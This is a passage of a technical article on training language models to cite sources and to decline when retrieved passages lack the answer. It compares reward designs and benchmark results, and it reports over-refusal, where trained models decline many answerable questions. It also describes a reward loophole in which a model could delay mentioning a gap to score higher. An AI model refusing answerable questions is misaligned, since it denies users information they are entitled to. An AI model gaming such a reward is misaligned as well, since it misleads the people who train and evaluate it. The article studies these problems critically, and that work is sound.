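"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the evidence score compares an attempt with the best one in its group. If α is 0.3 (a value chosen for illustration), a right answer with the best evidence gets 1, and a right answer with half that evidence score gets 0.85. A wrong answer gets 0, however good its citations are.

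This keeps an agent from earning points for wrong answers with good citations, and it gives more guidance than a reward for the answer alone, which did little to improve citations in Khan and Bhuyan's test. But an agent that searches thoroughly and reports that the sources lack the answer earns 0, the same as for a wrong guess, so on such questions this reward has the same flaw as right-or-wrong benchmarks.

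*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B without needing a judge to decide whether a paper supports a passage. The model is given passages from published papers with the citation removed, searches for the missing paper, and gets a reward only for choosing the one that the original author cited. Such training data is plentiful, but another paper may support the passage just as well, and authors sometimes cite badly. The model must also choose one of the papers it found, so it gets no practice in declining.

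None of these rewards tests whether the model used the source it cites. CREDIT comes closer by training models to report what they relied on.

### Teaching citation and refusal together

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, trained models to cite and refuse at the same time. Their method, Trust-Align, builds pairs of good and bad answers:

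1. The researchers collect about 10,000 questions and find passages for each.
2. They mix relevant and irrelevant passages to make about 70,000 combinations, some of which lack the answer.
3. If the passages contain an answer, GPT-4 combines the known facts and their citations into the good answer. If they don't, the good answer is a refusal.
4. A version of Llama 2 answers the same questions. The researchers keep the most serious of its mistakes as the bad answers, which leaves 19,000 pairs.
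5. Training makes the good answer in each pair more likely relative to the bad one.

The bad answers cover five kinds of error: inaccurate answers, answers to unanswerable questions, refusals of answerable ones, redundant citations and citations that don't support their sentence.

To measure the result, the researchers average three F1 scores:

Trust-Score = (refusal score + answer score + citation score) / 3

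The refusal score is the average of two F1 scores, one for choosing when to answer and one for choosing when to refuse. Suppose 60 of 100 questions are answerable. A model answers 50 questions, 45 of them answerable, and refuses the other 50, 35 of them unanswerable. For answering, precision is 45/50 and recall is 45/60, so F1 is 0.82. For refusing, precision is 35/50 and recall is 35/40, so F1 is 0.78. The average of the two gives a refusal score of 0.80.

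The answer score counts only facts that the passages contain. If a reference answer lists five facts and the passages contain three of them, a model needs only those three for full marks and gets no credit for recalling the other two. This fixes the problem with tests that reward any correct answer, even if no source supports it.

These are the results for Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. The first figure in each pair is for FRONT, an earlier method of training models to cite, and the second is for Trust-Align:

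| Test set | Questions that are answerable | Questions answered | Answer score | Citation score | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64% | 99% → 56% | 62 → 54 | 66 → 88 | 57 → 69 |
| QAMPARI | 30% | 100% → 22% | 14 → 35 | 20 → 59 | 19 → 55 |
| ELI5 | 21% | 99.5% → 15.5% | 19 → 21 | 45 → 50 | 27 → 45 |

The model trained with FRONT answered almost every question, while the one trained with Trust-Align answered fewer questions than the passages could support. Even if every question the Trust-Align model answered was answerable, it must have refused at least 12% of the answerable questions in ASQA, 24% in QAMPARI and 25% in ELI5.

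Over-refusal was worse on ExpertQA, which wasn't part of the training. The published scores imply that about 31% of its questions were answerable. The trained model answered 16% of all questions, so it refused at least 48% of the answerable ones. A trained three-billion-parameter model answered 7% of all questions and refused at least 77% of the answerable ones. It still got a higher Trust-Score than the same model trained with FRONT (49.0 against 40.5), partly because its few answers were well cited. Anyone who uses this score should also report how many answerable questions the system refused.

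The refusal examples were necessary, though. When Song and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter model only on answerable questions, it answered every question in ASQA, and its citation score was 81, compared with 88 when the training included refusals.

Trust-Align also treats refusal as all or nothing. A question counts as answerable if the passages support at least one expected fact, and a refusal contains no facts. This training does not teach a model to answer most of a question about Artemisia's life and say which one date is missing from the passages.

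### Training on one missing sentence

A model could learn to refuse whenever a question looks difficult or concerns an unusual topic. Minimal pairs make this habit harder to learn, because the two versions of a question differ only in whether one necessary fact is present. Tsvilodub and colleagues used complete math problems and versions of them from which other researchers had removed a single quantity.

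Gu and colleagues trained on complete and incomplete problems with a method they call Judge-Then-Solve. The model must first write whether the question is answerable. If it writes that it isn't, it has to stop reasoning and decline. After learning this format from 1,091 examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning. Most of the reward checks the format and whether the final answer matches the judgment. The part for the task itself works like this:

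| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A fact is missing | not possible | 0 | 1 |

The −1 is there to prevent over-refusal. If a model would solve 90% of complete problems, this part of the reward favors declining only when the chance that a fact is missing is above about two thirds. These are the results on new questions:

| Method | DeepSeek: declined when a fact was missing | DeepSeek: correct when nothing was missing | Qwen3: declined when a fact was missing | Qwen3: correct when nothing was missing |
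|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.6% | 91.8% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Prompt only | 52.7% | 89.1% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with the task reward only | 52.7% | 90.3% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 86.8% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

After Judge-Then-Solve, both models declined more than 99% of the time when they had noticed a gap. This is partly because the format requires a model to stop once it has written that a question is unanswerable. Qwen3 noticed gaps about as often as it had with a prompt (72.9% against 72.8%), so almost all its remaining failures to decline came from gaps it never mentioned in its reasoning. The DeepSeek model declined 7.6% of the answerable questions, and Qwen3 declined 5.3%.

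Tsvilodub and colleagues instead reward a model for stopping soon after it notices a gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. "Correct" is 1 if the model rightly answers or declines, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model rightly declines after first mentioning the gap in sentence 10. It earns 0.625 if its reasoning runs to 40 sentences in total, and 0.92 if it stops after 12. But it could also write 40 sentences, not mention the gap until the 38th, and earn 0.975, which defeats the purpose. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out this loophole and report that their models didn't exploit it.

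After this training, four models declined an average of 17.5 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions, according to the paper's main text (the abstract gives 14.7%). The share of answerable questions they answered correctly fell by three points, compared with nine when the researchers only penalized long reasoning. Rewarding only the right outcome lowered that share by two points but shortened the reasoning much less.

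Two of the researchers behind Judge-Then-Solve then tried training on a single question. In Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, the question is how much a 36-minute payphone call costs if the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute. It leaves out the rate for the first 16 minutes. A frozen copy of the model serves as the teacher and receives an extra instruction to answer if the information is sufficient and otherwise abstain. The student doesn't receive the instruction, and training reduces the difference between their probabilities for each next token:

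difference = Σ P(student) × log(P(student) / P(teacher))

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and is zero if the two copies agree. Ten rounds of training raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen3-4B declined from 47.0% to 86.1%, compared with 74.8% for the instruction alone. The share of answerable questions it answered correctly fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and it declined 3.2% of answerable questions.

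When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained on the complete problem, the gain disappeared. Overall accuracy was 66.1%, against 66.9% for the untrained model. This is expected because the instruction hardly changes the answer to a complete problem, so the student has little to learn from the teacher. However, training on another complete arithmetic problem raised accuracy to 74.3%, so a problem can help even when no fact is missing.

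Accuracy depends on which question is used for training, although the paper's title promises that one example is enough. Training on the payphone problem gave an overall accuracy of 86.6%. Six other unanswerable problems gave between 66.7% and 83.9%, while the instruction alone gave 81.9%. The researchers' proposed method for picking a good example ranked the payphone problem 541st out of 599. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the instruction worked better than the training.

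In all three studies, the model sees the whole question, and the question lacks information needed to answer it. A model that cites must instead compare a question with many retrieved passages, and a further search might find what is missing. Nobody has shown that training on incomplete questions teaches a model to notice when retrieved passages lack the information it needs.

### Answering, asking or abstaining

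Sometimes the user can supply the missing fact. If someone asks when Gentileschi died and the pages cover both Artemisia and Orazio, the best reply is to ask which one they mean. If the question names Artemisia and no page gives the date of her death, asking the user won't help.

The scoring rule for guessing also applies to this choice. Suppose a wrong answer loses 2 points, asking the user an extra question deducts 0.1, and abstaining scores 0. With a 50% chance of picking the right Gentileschi, answering immediately has an expected score of 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, or −0.5. If asking first raises the chance of a right answer to 95%, the expected score is 0.95 − 2 × 0.05 − 0.1, or 0.75.

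In *PassiveQA*, Baidya (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to make this choice. In one of his examples, a user asks whether they are entitled to redundancy pay. The system finds the correct rule and replies that employees are entitled to it after two years of service. The user has worked there for 14 months, but the system never asks. Its reply matches the source but doesn't tell the user whether they qualify.

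For each question, the training data listed what was known, what was missing, and the right action. After training on 9,000 examples, the model abstained in 58.1% of the cases that called for it, compared with 13.3% for the best system without training. Its rate of unsupported answers was still 33.8%, down from 42.7% for a basic retrieval system.

Baidya concludes that developers can't get this behavior without training. His evidence is that three retrieval systems chose the right action 34% to 38% of the time, when choosing at random among the three actions would score 33%, but this shows only that those three systems failed. Prompting alone raised abstention considerably in the studies by Gu and colleagues and by Li and Gu, though they gave models only two choices. The trained model also had the advantage of learning from examples labeled the same way as the test.

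### Options without training

A developer who can't train the model can still change its instructions and add checks before and after it writes. Adding a short instruction is the easiest first step. Li and Gu's two-sentence instruction raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen3-8B declined from 47.8% to 78.7%, while correct answers to answerable questions fell only from 92.1% to 90.0%. For a system that cites, the instruction should also specify what to do when only part of the answer is missing.

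The same instruction can have opposite effects on different models. Song and colleagues found that, with a prompt that allowed refusals, Llama 3 8B answered 0.65% of the ExpertQA questions and Llama 3.2 1B answered 90%. Both are small models from 2024, but developers should test any such prompt on both answerable and unanswerable questions, because testing only one kind would miss either needless refusals or answers the model should have declined to give.

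Before a model answers, a sufficiency check has a second model read the question and the retrieved passages to judge whether the passages contain enough information. This probably works better than a threshold on search scores. Baidya combined several such scores, including how closely the passages matched the question, and the system still almost never abstained when it should have. In the study by Joren and colleagues, a language model that read the passages did much better.

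Even a check as accurate as that one (93%) shouldn't trigger refusals by itself. Suppose 800 of 1,000 questions are answerable and the check makes errors equally often on both kinds. It flags 186 of the 200 unanswerable questions, but also 56 answerable ones, so almost a quarter of the flagged questions had an answer in the passages. It is better to respond to a flag by searching again or asking the user for a missing detail, and to refuse only as a last step. For a question with several parts, the check can list the facts needed and mark which ones the passages contain, so that one missing date doesn't block the whole answer.

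After the model writes an answer, a support check compares each sentence with the passages it cites. When a sentence fails, the software should first look for better evidence in the text the model already has, since that fixed many incomplete citations in the clinical guideline test. If it finds none, it can narrow the sentence to what the source supports, mark it as unsourced or delete it. Deleting is easiest to automate but makes the answer less complete. A link checker can run at the same time, since it tests only whether the links work.

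If the software instead generates several answers and keeps the one the checker scores highest, it has the same problem as picking answers by their ALCE score, so a different grader should measure the final quality. The support check also needs an exception for sentences that report missing information, such as "The sources do not give her place of death", or it will delete them.
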